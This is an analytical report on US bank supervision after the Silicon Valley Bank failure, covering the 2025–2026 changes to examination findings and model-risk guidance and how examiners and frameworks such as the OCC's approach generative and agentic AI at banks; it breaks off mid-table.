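The Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors found many of the problems but were "too deliberative", gathering more evidence and seeking consensus while the bank's condition worsened. In late 2021 the new team wanted to lower some ratings, but it hesitated to do so only months after the regional team had called the bank satisfactory, and it postponed the ratings for six months. When the bank failed its liquidity stress test in 2022, supervisors accepted that the shortfall was only "operational", although it broke a federal rule and should have led to an MRIA. Newell complained that supervisors had not enforced the liquidity rules, so the industry and the Federal Reserve agree on more than their public statements suggest.

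The reviews disagree more about why supervisors were slow. Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that from about 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting, although no formal policy required it. The law firm Davis Polk pointed out that the Fed's Office of Inspector General (OIG) did not blame a less assertive culture under Randal Quarles, the vice chair for supervision at the time. Davis Polk considered the OIG more independent than the Fed's reviewers.

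The two reviews also differ on why the 2021 enforcement agreement on technology was abandoned. According to the Federal Reserve, staff dropped it because they felt policymakers would not pursue it. According to the Federal Reserve OIG, the agreement would have needed a legal review in Washington, and officials consulted the state regulator and decided to monitor the bank's progress instead. Both accounts could easily be true, since staff who expect little support have less reason to insist on a long legal review.

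Earlier downgrades might have slowed the bank's growth. After the August 2022 downgrade, the Federal Reserve restricted the bank's ability to buy other financial companies. But most of the growth came from deposits, and the downgrades that supervisors considered in 2021 were for liquidity and management. Acting faster on those two areas would not have changed the bank's bond holdings unless it also led someone to examine the bonds more closely.

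Examiners did not criticize the interest-rate model until November 2022, when it was probably too late for an easy remedy. Unrealized losses had reached 110 percent of capital in the third quarter, and selling the bonds would have made those losses real. When the bank announced a bond sale and a plan to raise capital in March 2023, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. The best time to hedge or sell was in 2021 or the spring of 2022, when either would have cost much less.

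### Incentives, inexperience and hindsight

Tarullo attributes the weak follow-through to examiners' incentives as well as to the individuals involved. An examiner who works through the agency's list of priorities has some protection if trouble appears elsewhere, while one who pursues an unlisted risk may be overruled by superiors and lose standing with the bank. He suggests that the Silicon Valley Bank record fits this account, and the rigid use of recommended hours and the postponed interest-rate review are reasonably consistent with it.

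The examiners' inexperience could have produced much the same record. The regional examiners mostly knew smaller banks, and about eight of them covered Silicon Valley Bank. A former senior supervisor told Tarullo that everything had gone wrong. The reviews contain little about what supervisors said to one another. As Tarullo acknowledges, outsiders often cannot tell whether an examiner raised the right concern and a superior dismissed it, or nobody thought of it.

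He adds several cautions about learning from such cases. The public normally sees supervisors' work only after a bank fails, so it never learns how many failures they prevented. People who know the outcome will harshly judge some decisions that were difficult but reasonable at the time. Reviewers choose which facts to report and may want to protect or blame particular people or offices.

Hindsight probably makes the danger look more obvious than it was. The bank disclosed its unrealized losses in its public accounts, yet on March 1, 2023, 12 stock analysts rated its shares a buy, 11 a hold and only one a sell, according to the Federal Reserve. The credit rating agencies had not changed their ratings for years. Some investors were more suspicious, and bets against the shares had been increasing since April 2022.

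The examiners' response to the changed assumptions is harder to excuse, because they could have questioned them without predicting a bank run. Tarullo is cautious about hindsight, but he writes that "a redder flag for supervisors is hard to imagine." Other banks may well have lengthened their deposit assumptions in 2022 too. If examiners objected and those banks hedged in time, we may not know about it, because the examiners' letters are still confidential.

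## How US regulators changed findings and model guidance in 2025 and 2026

Between October 2025 and November 2026, the three federal bank regulators made it harder for examiners to issue findings about a bank's processes, and they stopped criticizing banks for departing from the guidance on models. They hoped to change what banks do as well. The OCC reasoned in its examiner policy, *Matters Requiring Attention* (PPM 5400-11, 2026), that if examiners concentrate on the largest financial risks, managers and boards will shift their resources to those risks too.

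These changes are therefore a rough test of whether banks focus their effort on what examiners check. If they do, banks should cut back the model work they did mainly for examiners, such as yearly reviews of minor models, and keep the work that protects their own money. If banks carry on as before, they either valued the work all along or expect examiners to ask for it again.

### A higher bar for findings

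The Federal Reserve issued a statement of operating principles for its supervisors in October 2025. Guynn and Williams (2026), who run the Federal Reserve's supervision division, replaced it the following April with *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* and told staff not to assume that past practices should continue.

Supervisors may now issue an MRA over a bank's safety only if the problem, left alone, would create "a significant probability of significant harm" to the bank's finances, or has already done significant harm. They need enough evidence to make their estimate plausible. The Federal Reserve is still working on numerical tests, but Guynn and Williams named two outcomes that would clearly count as significant harm: a loss that leaves the bank less than well capitalized, whether it values its assets at cost or at market prices, and a large outflow of cash in a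 short time.

Silicon Valley Bank's bond losses would have met the first of these tests by late 2022. JPMorgan's faulty risk model would probably have met neither test in 2012, because the bank could easily absorb the loss. An examiner would therefore have needed another argument that the harm was significant.

The OCC and FDIC proposed a rule in October 2025, received 36 comments and published the final version in the Federal Register on September 1, 2026. It took effect on November 2. Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026) notes that the Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance. The Federal Reserve could reverse that guidance with another memo, but the OCC and FDIC would normally have to invite public comment again to change their rule.

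| | Federal Reserve | OCC and FDIC |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for an MRA over safety | Significant probability of significant harm to the bank's finances, or significant harm already done | An imprudent practice that could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm in foreseeable conditions, or already has |
| Grounds for enforcement over an unsafe practice | "Abnormal probability of abnormal harm", or abnormal harm already done | An imprudent practice that is likely to cause material financial harm, or already has |
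| Numerical threshold | In development | None |

The rule also allows an MRA or enforcement action over a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Examiners can still issue MRAs for violations of banking law, but the OCC and FDIC intend to do so only for substantive ones, such as repeated violations or insider misconduct.

The OCC and FDIC recognized that one employee's misconduct at a very large bank would rarely meet a test based on material harm to the whole bank, so they left individuals out of the rule. Problems with a single model are similarly unlikely to meet that test. The agencies partly addressed this by telling examiners to look at particular business lines in larger and riskier banks, where a smaller harm can count as material. At a community bank, examiners will generally consider the bank as a whole.

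### Observations that a bank can ignore

A weakness that falls short of a matter requiring attention (MRA) can become a supervisory observation. OCC examiners must put an observation in writing, state that the bank does not have to act on it, and normally send it to executives rather than the board. They cannot ask the bank for a plan to address the observation, and they cannot turn it into an MRA just because the bank ignored it.

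Examiners may still use the facts behind an observation to support a lower rating. But at the largest banks, that threat is weaker than it was. Tarullo points out that, under the Federal Reserve's revised rating system, a large bank can count as "well managed" even if its governance and controls are deficient.

If banks work on findings because of the deadlines and follow-up visits, they will probably do much less about observations. The OCC will have trouble checking this, because its examiners must record their observations but may not track how banks respond.

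### Closing findings sooner

The Federal Reserve and the OCC now require examiners to close a finding once the bank has fixed the problem. Examiners used to keep many findings open to see whether the fix would last, but now they issue a new finding if the problem returns. If the bank's internal auditors have checked the fix and examiners consider them competent, examiners should rely on that check.

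This should free bank staff from defending work they finished long ago, but it is less suited to fixes that a bank must keep up. A bank can show in a day that it has corrected a formula, whereas it needs months to show that it is monitoring a model every month. If examiners close a finding about monitoring as soon as the new process works, the bank has less reason to keep the process going.

Examiners who rely on internal audit also need to question the auditors' work when they have reason to. Neither the OCC nor the New York Fed did this enough at JPMorgan. Under the new policy, examiners with specific doubts about a well-rated audit team may request limited extra information.

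The OCC has kept some requirements for the remaining MRAs. Examiners must identify the root cause or direct the bank to find it, and they normally check progress every quarter. A bank may therefore get fewer findings but feel more pressure to resolve each one.

### Rewarding banks that report their own problems

If a bank finds a serious weakness itself and promptly begins a reasonable fix, Federal Reserve supervisors will now presume that the weakness warrants an observation instead of an MRA. The OCC may still issue an MRA in such cases, but it labels the MRA "self-identified" and considers the bank's initiative when deciding what more the bank must do.

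The Federal Reserve's approach could improve model validation. Validators who wrote down a serious flaw used to risk having examiners repeat it in an MRA, so managers had a reason to prefer vaguer reports. Now a frank report may protect the bank. Some banks will probably record known problems shortly before an examination to get the lighter treatment, but recording them late is still more useful than not recording them at all.

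### Fewer comparisons between banks

The Federal Reserve has also restricted horizontal reviews, which compare one practice across several banks. Its supervisors can now conduct them at large banks only if a senior official decides that the benefits outweigh the costs. *Supervisory Developments* explains that the Federal Reserve used to conduct reviews with a uniform scope across nearly all banks with more than $100 billion in assets, apart from the eight most important. Starting in 2026, it reviews smaller groups of similar banks, and it will not criticize a bank merely for falling short of best practice.

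Comparisons are especially useful for judging model assumptions. An examiner may accept a bank's assumption that depositors will stay for five years unless she sees that ten similar banks assume two. Tarullo accepts some limit on horizontal reviews because examiners may have used them to impose particular procedures, but he thinks requiring specific approval may restrict the reviews much more than that.

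Horizontal work can also delay other supervision, as it did at JPMorgan and may have at Silicon Valley Bank. Smaller reviews that finish sooner might avoid some of these delays.

### Model guidance without criticism

The first change to model guidance came in October 2025, when the OCC told community banks in a bulletin that its guidance "does not, and should not be interpreted to, require" yearly validation. SR 11-7 had called for a yearly review of each model, but had never set a yearly schedule for full validation. The OCC probably issued the correction because some banks or examiners had been treating yearly validation as compulsory. This is modest evidence that banks had been responding to what they thought examiners wanted, even where the guidance did not ask for it.

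On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, known as SR 26-2. In its cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve cited 15 years of experience and advances in modelling. The guidance itself, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which the next section covers.

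| Topic | SR 11-7 | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
| How often to check models | A review at least once a year | Depends on the model, its use and how often it changes |
| Model inventory | An expectation for banks | "Common industry practice" |
| Who validates | Generally people with no part in building or using the model | Rigor matters more than how the bank organizes its staff |
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that applies theory to produce estimates | A *complex* quantitative method of this kind |

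The agencies have kept much of their earlier approach. They still describe effective challenge by independent experts as sound practice and divide validation into the same three parts. The bigger change is that a bank can depart from these practices without supervisory criticism. Examiners may act only if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

The word "complex" gives banks more room to decide that a borderline tool is not a model and so needs no validation. The agencies also excluded simple arithmetic calculations, "such as those found within spreadsheets". JPMorgan's value-at-risk model ran on spreadsheets but would still count as a model because it used statistical theory. Other cases will be harder to classify.

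The new guidance also accepts that a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it, if the bank tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and adds suitable controls. This is sensible in a real emergency, but urgent need is also the argument that a trading desk close to its risk limit would be most likely to make.

### One validation gap under two standards

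Suppose a bank supervised by the OCC has $60 billion in assets and $6 billion in capital. It uses its mortgage model to forecast losses on $600 million of holiday-home loans, a type of loan the model's developer never considered. Nobody has validated the model for this use or written down why it should work. If the model predicts losses of 1 percent and actual losses are 3 percent, the bank will lose $12 million more than it expected, or 0.2 percent of its capital.

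Under the old approach, an examiner who asked for a validation report and learned that there was none could write an MRA. The bank would appoint someone to fix the gap, set a deadline and have its auditors check the work. It might then wait months for examiners to close the finding.

Under the new standard, an examiner can cite a bank for a missing report only by showing that the gap is imprudent and could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm. An unexpected loss of $12 million would hardly qualify, so the bank would receive an observation at most. That seems fair, since the bank may have better uses for its validators' time.

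Now suppose the holiday-home loans total $15 billion. The same error would cost $300 million, or 5 percent of capital:

| | Old standard | New standard, $600 million of loans | New standard, $15 billion of loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely result | MRA | An observation or nothing | MRA, if the examiner has reason to doubt the forecast |
| Must the bank act? | Yes | No | Yes |
| When examiners close the matter | Often after waiting to see if the fix lasts | Nothing to close | When the fix works |

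The second case shows that, under the new standard, an examiner may have less evidence that a model is dangerous when the bank has done less to check it. To justify an MRA, the examiner needs some reason to think the model's forecast is too low, and a bank would normally find that out through a validation.

The OCC and FDIC declined to require a calculation of the likely harm, so the examiner could still argue from the size of the portfolio and other banks' losses on similar loans. But making that argument takes more skill and time than noticing a missing report.

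### Did findings about process crowd out real risk?

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, and the Bank Policy Institute believe that findings about process have distracted examiners and banks from financial risk. The Bank Policy Institute's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2025), a comment letter supporting the OCC and FDIC rule, points out that at least two-thirds of the outstanding findings in recent Federal Reserve reports concerned governance and controls. Of the 31 findings open at Silicon Valley Bank when it failed, the institute counted 13 on information technology and security and only one on interest-rate risk.

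These figures show that findings about process were common, but not that they were trivial. For example, an MRA about JPMorgan's hurried model approval would presumably also have counted as a governance and controls finding.

The Bank Policy Institute has better evidence that examinations compete with other work. In its survey of member banks, the hours employees spent on financial regulation and examiners' demands rose 61 percent from 2016 to 2023, while total hours rose 20 percent. The institute's paper *The Bank Examination Problem, and How to Fix It* (2024) adds that top executives spent 42 percent of their time on this work and boards spent 44 percent.

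It also quotes the head of M&T Bank on the bank's examinations in 2016. Six agencies conducted 27 examinations, with at least one under way in 50 of the year's 52 weeks. Before they arrived, examiners sent more than 1,200 requests, and the bank supplied over 225,000 pages. The examiners made another 2,500 requests on site.

The surveys come from banks that want lighter supervision, and they count the ordinary work of obeying the law together with examiners' demands. But the totals are large enough that some crowding out of other work is very likely. It is less clear that banks would spend the time they save on managing risk, because the institute's own list of neglected work includes strategy, innovation and recruiting as well as risk planning.

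Opponents of the rule told the OCC and FDIC that weak policies can be an early sign of financial trouble, and that the rule might encourage banks to pursue profit at the expense of controls. The agencies replied that the first claim did not match their experience and that they expected banks to operate prudently. JPMorgan's case gives the opponents some support. In 2010 the OCC issued an MRA because the bank's Chief Investment Office lacked risk-management policies, more than a year before the office's big losses began. Under the new standard, the same weakness might well lead only to an observation. But the MRA did little good because the OCC did not follow up on it.

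The OCC and FDIC also argue that the new standard would have allowed an MRA at Silicon Valley Bank in 2022, since examiners could have foreseen a large rise in interest rates. The new standard probably would have allowed one, but the old standard did too, and examiners still waited until November to criticize the bank's interest-rate model.

### What the changes ask of examiners

Tarullo agrees with the banks that when a topic is on the agency's list of priorities, examiners may issue an MRA over a minor problem to show their superiors that they are working on that topic, or may insist that every bank follow the same "best practice". But he calls the focus on material financial risk alone "badly misguided".

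He worries that nobody outside the agencies can tell which processes examiners are now neglecting. These might include validation of the models that banks use to calculate capital for their trading positions, in which case the public might not find out until a market shock caused unexpectedly large losses. Banks can complain to the agency's leaders or to Congress about an examiner they consider too strict, but nobody is likely to complain about one who overlooks a bad model.

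Federal Reserve examiners still review some model assumptions. In the second half of 2025, their liquidity examinations at large banks covered the deposit assumptions in the banks' own stress tests, according to *Supervisory Developments*. Silicon Valley Bank had loosened its assumptions in a test of this kind. The Federal Reserve's description does not specify how deeply examiners looked at validation.

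Tarullo also worries that when leaders demand more proof before an examiner can act, they discourage examiners from using their judgment. Over the years, he has asked many supervisors why the prospect of being blamed for a bank failure doesn't make them more assertive. They typically answered that a failure is unlikely and far off, while ignoring the leadership's priorities has immediate consequences for their careers. He admits his survey was unscientific.

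In the Federal Reserve's principles, Guynn and Williams expect examiners to use their judgment and to report serious financial risks to their superiors if existing tools cannot deal with them. But they also encourage banks to report supervisors who break the principles, so an examiner with a strong but unproven suspicion about a model now has to consider that the bank may complain to a senior official. The OCC conceded that the narrower standard could delay the discovery of risks, though it thought this unlikely.

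The changes may also have little effect. The American Action Forum warned that the new focus "may remain largely theoretical" unless the culture among supervisors changes. Banks that expect this have reason to keep their validation files in order.

In an October 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that the limits make it harder for supervisors to act on AI-enabled threats. The OCC and FDIC wrote that a severe enough cybersecurity weakness can still justify an MRA under the rule. They gave unsupported operating systems and poor patching as examples of weaknesses that other controls may not offset. But they also ruled out MRAs based on speculative harm, so Warren's objection is strongest for new kinds of attack, which may not yet have caused losses that an examiner could cite.

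Examinations can also take time away from security work. Banks' heads of information security told the Bank Policy Institute in 2023 that they spent 30 to 50 percent of their time on compliance and dealing with examiners, and their teams spent 70 percent. Fewer findings about minor security procedures might give those teams more time to deal with attacks.

### The numbers so far

The number of findings has fallen. At banks with less than $100 billion in assets, outstanding findings dropped notably in 2025, to roughly the level before the 2023 bank failures. They also fell at larger banks in the second half of the year. These are the Federal Reserve's totals for the end of 2025, with averages calculated from the number of institutions in each group:

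| Group | Institutions | Outstanding findings | Average per institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight most important US banks | 8 | 121 | 15.1 |
| Other US banks with $100 billion or more | 16 | 162 | 10.1 |
| Foreign banks with $100 billion or more in the US | 17 | 174 | 10.2 |
| US banks with $10 billion to $100 billion | 98 | 154 | 1.6 |
| US banks with less than $10 billion | 3,316 | 1,007 | 0.3 |

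The mix of subjects in outstanding findings at large banks barely changed in the second half of 2025, apart from a slight rise in the share about capital. This is only limited evidence that examiners had not yet turned from process to financial risk, because many outstanding findings date from earlier years and the mix would be slow to reflect a change in new ones.

The totals for 2026 will be even harder to interpret. In February the Federal Reserve began reviewing every outstanding finding about safety and soundness, and by the end of March it had closed some and downgraded others to observations. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the FDIC is ending its older types of finding and will either convert each outstanding one to an MRA or close it. A bank can therefore end up with fewer findings without having done any work on the problems.

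Tarullo cites an October 2025 news report that the Federal Reserve would cut its supervision staff by 30 percent. Fewer examiners would probably write fewer findings, whatever the standard for issuing them.

Counts of findings measure examiners' activity, so the test requires separate data on what banks do. The ProSight survey described earlier can serve as a baseline because it took place before SR 26-2. If later surveys show that banks not only review minor models less but also fully validate their riskiest models less often, examiners had probably been supporting some of the important work too.

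Researchers could make the comparison more convincing by tracking validation at banks slightly above and below the $30 billion threshold in SR 26-2, much as Rezende and Wu compared banks on either side of the limit for longer examination cycles. This would require the banks' validation dates from before and after April 2026, which generally only supervisors can request.

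## How examiners are approaching generative AI in banks

Suppose a large bank decides on loan applications with a conventional machine-learning model that scores applicants on their income and debts. SR 26-2, the model guidance US regulators issued in April 2026, covers this model. If the bank replaces it with a chatbot-style system that reads the application and writes a recommendation, the guidance no longer applies, even though the loans and borrowers are the same.

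The agencies excluded two kinds of AI from the new guidance: generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, and agentic AI, which takes actions through software, such as starting a payment. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists this exclusion and simpler expectations for validating vendor models among the main changes from the old guidance. The two changes probably overlap a good deal, because few banks can build a large language model themselves.

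Regulators have signaled that generative AI is moving too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, according to Stanley's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026). The OCC (2026) wrote in its April bulletin that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk in general and banks' use of AI. Such a request imposes no rules, but agencies use it to collect views before deciding whether to write any.

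American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* supports the decision to drop SR 11-7 for language models, because applying it rigidly had been slowing careful deployment, but argues that dropping it without a replacement "is where the risk lives." The article also predicts that examiners will keep asking banks how they test and monitor their AI. It notes that GAO had found that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, although the agencies issued it as guidance, so banks had reason not to rely on the "guidance" label.

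### Questions in routine examinations

Examiners were already asking about AI by June 2026. *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report published in the Daily Record, relies on three unnamed people familiar with the examinations. They said the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas, such as lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening. One said AI now comes up in every bank examination.

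Examiners asked whether a bank could shut down an AI system with a "kill switch" and who had the authority to use it. They asked whether a tool could reach or infer data beyond its authorized limits, which is a concern with software designed to connect information across systems. They also asked how a bank checks its vendors and their subcontractors, and whether it could leave a vendor after a safety breach.

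Three anonymous sources can't establish how thorough these discussions were or how many banks had them. The sources said regulators were mostly trying to learn and were not yet telling banks what to do. But if an examiner asks a bank to map its AI, the bank will do so even if no guidance requires it. The bank will probably also make sure it can show that it has a kill switch. An examiner will find it harder to judge whether the person in charge of the switch would recognize a failure in time to use it.

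Bowman of the Federal Reserve said in May that regulators should assess whether their guidance is "fit for the future". In July she argued that low-risk uses of AI should be regulated more lightly (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). To apply that principle, examiners need a way to tell low-risk uses from high-risk ones, and two sets of regulators published ways to do this in the autumn.

### The state regulators' playbook

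State regulators acted first, through the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents them. On September 16, 2026, it released an AI Supervisory Framework to help state examiners assess AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank companies, according to its announcement on Targeted News Service. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), but most of the very largest banks have national charters and are supervised by the OCC.

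The state regulators' AI exam playbook consists mainly of questions for examiners to ask, documents for them to request, and risk tiers. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) notes that it also covers the generative systems that the federal model guidance leaves out. By mid-November, state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision. PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) describes more concrete expectations for how institutions document their use of AI, manage its risks and protect consumers.

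Since the playbook is public, a bank can read the questions before the examiner arrives. For a small bank with no AI specialist, this is largely a good thing, because the list works as free advice on what to check. The three parts differ in how easily a bank can prepare for them, though:

- A bank can write a missing AI policy in the week before an examination, so a request for documents is the easiest part to satisfy late.
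- Questions are harder to prepare for if the examiner puts them to the people who use the system. A loan officer who can show how she checked yesterday's AI recommendations has probably been checking them all along.
- Risk tiers let examiners spend more time where a system could do more harm. But if examiners start from the bank's own rating, the bank has a reason to rate a borderline system low.

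### The OCC's framework

The OCC followed seven weeks later, on November 4, with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin announcing a framework for its own examiners. "Super Intelligence" is the federal government's new name for AI, from an executive order that President Trump signed in September. In the framework, the OCC uses the term for everything the legal definition of artificial intelligence used to cover, plus the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term can include even a simple agent that follows fixed rules.

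The framework is for AI in ordinary banking work, including lending, payments, fraud detection and customer service. The OCC groups its sixteen components under six "pillars", with human review and cybersecurity each appearing under two. The examples in the last column come from the summary in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), except for the last row, which follows the OCC's own description.

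| Pillar | Components | What a bank might do or show |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Write down what the system may do, which data it may reach and when a person must step in |
| Risk | Risk classification | Assess who could be harmed, and whether the bank could reverse a mistake |
| Control | Human review, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity | Limit an agent's permissions and its access to other software |
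| Oversight | Governance, human review, performance monitoring, reporting | Name the person accountable for each use |
| Resilience | Operational resilience, cybersecurity | Test how to suspend the system and carry on without it |
| Assurance | Testing, documentation, vendor risk, internal audit | Show evidence that the controls keep working |

The OCC distinguishes two forms of human review. With a human "in the loop", a person approves each output or action before it takes effect. With a human "on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The choice would depend on the possible harm, how much the system does on its own, how easily the bank can undo a mistake, and how many decisions the system makes, since a person can read 50 loan recommendations a day but not 50,000 card payments.

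The component on model risk brings back some of what SR 26-2 left out. The OCC suggests that banks can adapt principles from model risk management. For example, the timing of validation could depend on how quickly the system changes, whether a vendor updates it continuously, and how non-deterministic it is, meaning how much its answers to the same question can vary.

### Ranking AI by what it can do

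The OCC suggests ranking a bank's uses of AI by their possible consequences, how much authority the bank gives the AI and how closely people supervise the result, more than by their technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

This ranking differs from SR 26-2, which covers only complex methods. The OCC's payment agent could be among the bank's most dangerous systems but too simple to count as a model, so an examiner who looked only at the model inventory would miss it.

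The ranking can also change without any change in the software. Suppose an agent refunds disputed card charges of up to $500. If a manager raises the limit to $50,000, the agent's mistakes can cost a hundred times as much.

The framework is not binding. The OCC tells banks that it does not expect them to use the framework to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), and much of the text describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026) reports that banks usually comply closely with such guidance anyway. Morrison Foerster sent its clients a component-by-component summary within nine days, saying the framework gave insight into what examiners may consider.

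The OCC's list of sixteen components may well affect banks more than its formal status suggests. A bank that wants an uneventful examination can create a file for each component. The files will be useful if writing them makes someone ask what an AI agent is allowed to do. But the bank could also put general statements under the OCC's headings, and an examiner with little time might accept them.

### Should AI be its own risk category?

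The OCC tells its examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category. If an AI system approves bad loans, that is a credit risk, and if it rejects applicants because of their race, the bank has broken lending law. Banks already have staff who manage those risks and understand the business involved. If AI had its own category, the problem could go to a committee that knows the technology but has no lending experience. Banks could also end up with a checklist that AI systems pass without anyone checking whether they make good decisions.

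Responsibility for the risks of one AI system can be divided among many people. Suppose a bank uses the same vendor's language model for lending, fraud alerts, sanctions screening and complaints, and a faulty update costs $5 million in each. Four managers might each report a modest problem without anyone noticing that the $20 million in losses had a single cause. The OCC hopes its framework will help examiners trace how AI affects several kinds of risk, but it does not ask banks to add those effects together.

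SR 26-2 discusses the combined risk of models that share assumptions, data or methods. That part would fit the four-department example well if the system were not generative.

The OCC is not entirely consistent about how separately banks should treat AI risk. It does not require them to define a separate appetite for AI risk (the amount they are willing to accept), but it suggests in the governance component that the board and senior managers may establish one. A bank could reasonably do either, and an examiner would have no basis in the framework for insisting on the other.

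### British and Canadian rules

Regulators in Britain and Canada have kept AI within their general rules on models:

| | United States | Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | SR 26-2 | SS1/23, from the Prudential Regulation Authority | Guideline E-23, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions |
| Generative AI | Excluded | Included if it meets a broad definition of a model | Included, since the definition names AI and machine learning |
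| Main audience | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets | Banks that use their own models to calculate capital | Federally regulated banks, insurers and trust companies |
| In effect | April 2026 | May 2024 | May 2027 |

The British definition of a model allows qualitative output, so a system that writes loan recommendations can qualify. In the United States, it was unclear whether such systems qualified, because their output is not a number, and SR 26-2 later excluded them.

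Including AI in the definition of a model lets British examiners criticize a bank for leaving a qualifying generative system out of its model inventory, whereas American examiners must first ask whether the bank keeps some other list. But a broad definition can fill an inventory with hundreds of minor uses, such as meeting summaries, and validators may spend time on those that they could spend checking the lending system. The definition also provides no method for validating text, which has no single correct answer to compare with later results.

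Banks that operate in both London and New York could provide a useful comparison. If they test the same AI system more thoroughly in London, the rules are probably affecting how much they test. If they test it equally in both cities, their own policies may matter more than the definition of a model.

### Where banks list their AI systems

American banks began separating AI from their other models before regulators did. In ProSight's 2026 survey, 59 percent of institutions recorded AI systems in a separate inventory, up from 14 percent in 2025. The share that put a separate AI committee or working group in charge of AI policy rose from 4 to 28 percent.

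How often banks validate a system depends a great deal on which list it is on:

| How the bank classifies the AI system | Institutions that never validate such systems |
|---|---|
| As a model | 13% |
| In a separate AI inventory | 42% |
| As a tool that is not a model | 60% |

Another 38 percent only sometimes validate the systems in a separate AI inventory. These figures fit the earlier prediction that banks will classify borderline activities outside the category that examiners check. Examiners are less likely to sample a system that is missing from the model inventory.

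The survey came before SR 26-2, so the banks could not have been reacting to the exclusion in that letter, although some may have expected it. A bank that wanted to hide its AI would also be unlikely to compile a list of it, because examiners can request that list as easily as any other document. In the same year, the share of institutions that managed non-model tools within their model-risk programs rose from 38 to 60 percent. That share should have fallen if banks were generally trying to escape those programs.

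The lists may simply reflect real differences between systems. A tool that summarizes meetings doesn't forecast anything, and its main dangers may be leaked data or an invented quotation. Security and privacy staff are probably better able to handle those than a validator trained to check default rates. Banks would naturally classify AI as a model when it does work they know how to validate, so the table doesn't show that moving a system to another list causes the bank to neglect it.

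The sample may also have changed. If there were 100 institutions in each year, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 12 percentage points, so chance can't plausibly explain a 45-point rise. A shift toward larger banks with more AI could explain part of it. But respondents' answers about barriers to validation, such as cost and lack of talent, were much the same as in the previous two years, which suggests the sample had not changed drastically. Some banks may also have had no AI to list in 2025.

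Banks probably created most of the new lists to sort their systems sensibly, but that does not fully explain the lack of validation. Forty-four percent of institutions do not monitor or test individual uses of AI, and another 31 percent do so only ad hoc. Some of these uses must be trials, since only 29 percent of institutions had any AI use in regular, monitored operation. Only 11 percent were using agentic AI. Reviewing the lists could settle much of the argument. The banks have sorted well if the unvalidated systems are mostly meeting summarizers, but if they include systems that recommend loans or clear sanctions alerts, the separate lists have become a way to avoid validation, even if the banks did not intend that.

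### Changes between examinations

Some AI risks can appear and do harm before the next examination, even if the bank keeps good records. One source is vendors' model changes. Suppose a vendor replaces the model behind a bank's lending assistant every seven weeks. A yearly validation would cover only one of about seven versions, so the bank would run unvalidated versions for 45 weeks of the year.

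If the bank starts validating a version the day it arrives and takes four weeks to finish, the report describes the system in use for only three weeks before the next version replaces it. An examiner who arrives on a random day has about a 6 percent chance of reading a report on the version in use. If the bank is on the 18-month examination cycle, the vendor will release about 11 versions between visits.

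A bank that tests one version in seven still learns something about the next one, because successive versions often behave alike. Some vendors also let customers stay on an older version for a time. But a new version can be better on average and worse at the task the bank uses it for, and a validation report on an older version would not show this.

The bank's own staff can cause a similar problem by changing the prompt, the written instructions that tell the system how to behave. Suppose a manager adds a line telling a customer-service assistant to keep its answers short. Customers may like the shorter answers, but the assistant may start leaving out a fee warning that the law requires. The change takes a minute and needs no programmer, so staff may not think of it as a change to a model.

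Staff can also widen an agent's permissions. The OCC suggests reassessing a system after a "material" change, but someone at the bank has to decide which changes are material. A manager who doubles an agent's $500 refund limit may reasonably consider that minor. Six doublings would raise the limit to $32,000, possibly without anyone reviewing the total increase.

Vendor updates, new prompts and wider permissions usually leave a record, such as a vendor's notice, a saved copy of the old prompt or an entry in an access log. Examiners could therefore ask for a list of every change since their last visit and test a few, instead of starting with the latest validation report. At Silicon Valley Bank, such a request could have drawn attention to the new deposit assumptions of April 2022. These requests would still come too late if a change caused harm within weeks, but they would give staff a reason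 to record changes and think about them when they make them.

### Risks missing from the usual records

More frequent examinations would help less with risks that leave no document for examiners to request. For example, an employee might paste a customer's accounts into a public chatbot to prepare a summary, and the bank can't list that use in its inventory if it doesn't know about it. In ProSight's survey, 62 percent of institutions questioned their departments every year to find new models and check the inventory, but staff may not mention a tool they are not supposed to use. Network records might reveal some of this use, though not if the employee used a personal phone.

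Human review can also weaken while the records appear to improve, because a reviewer who has repeatedly agreed with the system may well read later cases less carefully. Seventy-one percent of institutions told ProSight that they rely on a person to review AI output, by far the most common control. Reasonableness tests came second at 22 percent, and only 10 percent measured how often a system invents information.

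Suppose that a reviewer catches 80 percent of a lending assistant's mistakes. A year later the assistant is better, but the reviewer has come to trust it and catches only 30 percent:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
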